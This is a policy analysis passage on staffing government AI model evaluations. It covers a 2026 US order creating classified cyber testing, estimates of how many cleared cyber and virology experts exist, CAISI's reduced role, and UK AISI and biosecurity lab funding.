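On 2 June 2026, in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer a covered model for government testing for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

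Thirty days is too short to sponsor anyone for clearance, because a first Top Secret clearance takes about five months on average. The agencies therefore have to staff this work with people who are already cleared, though they need not have many. If developers submitted 24 models a year and six evaluators spent a month on each, the work would fill 12 full-time posts, or 24 if four models arrived in the same month. The middle estimate of the cleared cyber pool was 2,700 people, and the NSA presumably employs many of them. The order also gave the government's personnel office 60 days to widen hiring of cyber specialists through the US Tech Force, a federal recruitment scheme.

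A similar process for biology would be much harder to staff. Between 13 and 63 people with virology doctorates hold TS/SCI clearances, according to the earlier estimates, and few of them have tested AI models.

Security officials gained influence at CAISI's expense that summer. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. In July, according to NDTV, the White House left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate reports of software flaws. By November a White House office had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally, two former officials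 told the Associated Press.

If more testing moves to the security agencies, a larger share will need cleared staff, even if the total amount of testing stays the same. Academic scientists may also be less interested in a centre that can't publish, though this is a guess. OpenAI has instead lobbied for a stronger CAISI with more money. A House bill would give the centre $20 million a year, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the real need is closer to $100 million. If half of that $100 million went to staff at current costs, CAISI could employ 190 to 300 people, all of them citizens. That would be a large recruitment drive, and the centre has already struggled to keep a director.

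Outside auditors could increase demand for evaluators, but probably not for many with security clearances. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent evaluation firms, although the companies can limit those firms' access or drop them. A voluntary pact that leading companies signed with the White House in September provides for an external auditor. Auditors don't need state secrets to check whether a company followed its own safety procedures. They might need them to judge whether a model would help a real weapons programme, but a firm with no classified government contract has nobody to sponsor its staff for clearances. It could hire people who are already cleared, but their clearances would eventually lapse.

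Britain is adding money faster. The October 2026 Budget gave AISI another £120 million, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026) by techUK, the technology industry's trade body. If that covers four years and a third of it goes on staff at £130,000 each, it would pay for about 77 more people across all subjects. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) also announced £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, including £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab will use AI to detect and track biological threats, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This work is mostly different from testing models, but it needs many of the same scientists.

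techUK thinks a specialised institution will ensure that Britain has the technical talent it needs. In the short run the lab is more likely to compete for that talent. If it hired 50 biologists with experience of assessing misuse (a guess) and AISI wanted another 20, together they would need 70 of the 70 to 330 people in Britain estimated to have that experience and to be able to get DV. At the low end they would need every one of them. Drawing on all 3,300 clearable microbiologists and immunologists would be easier, but then the two employers would have to teach most recruits how to assess misuse.
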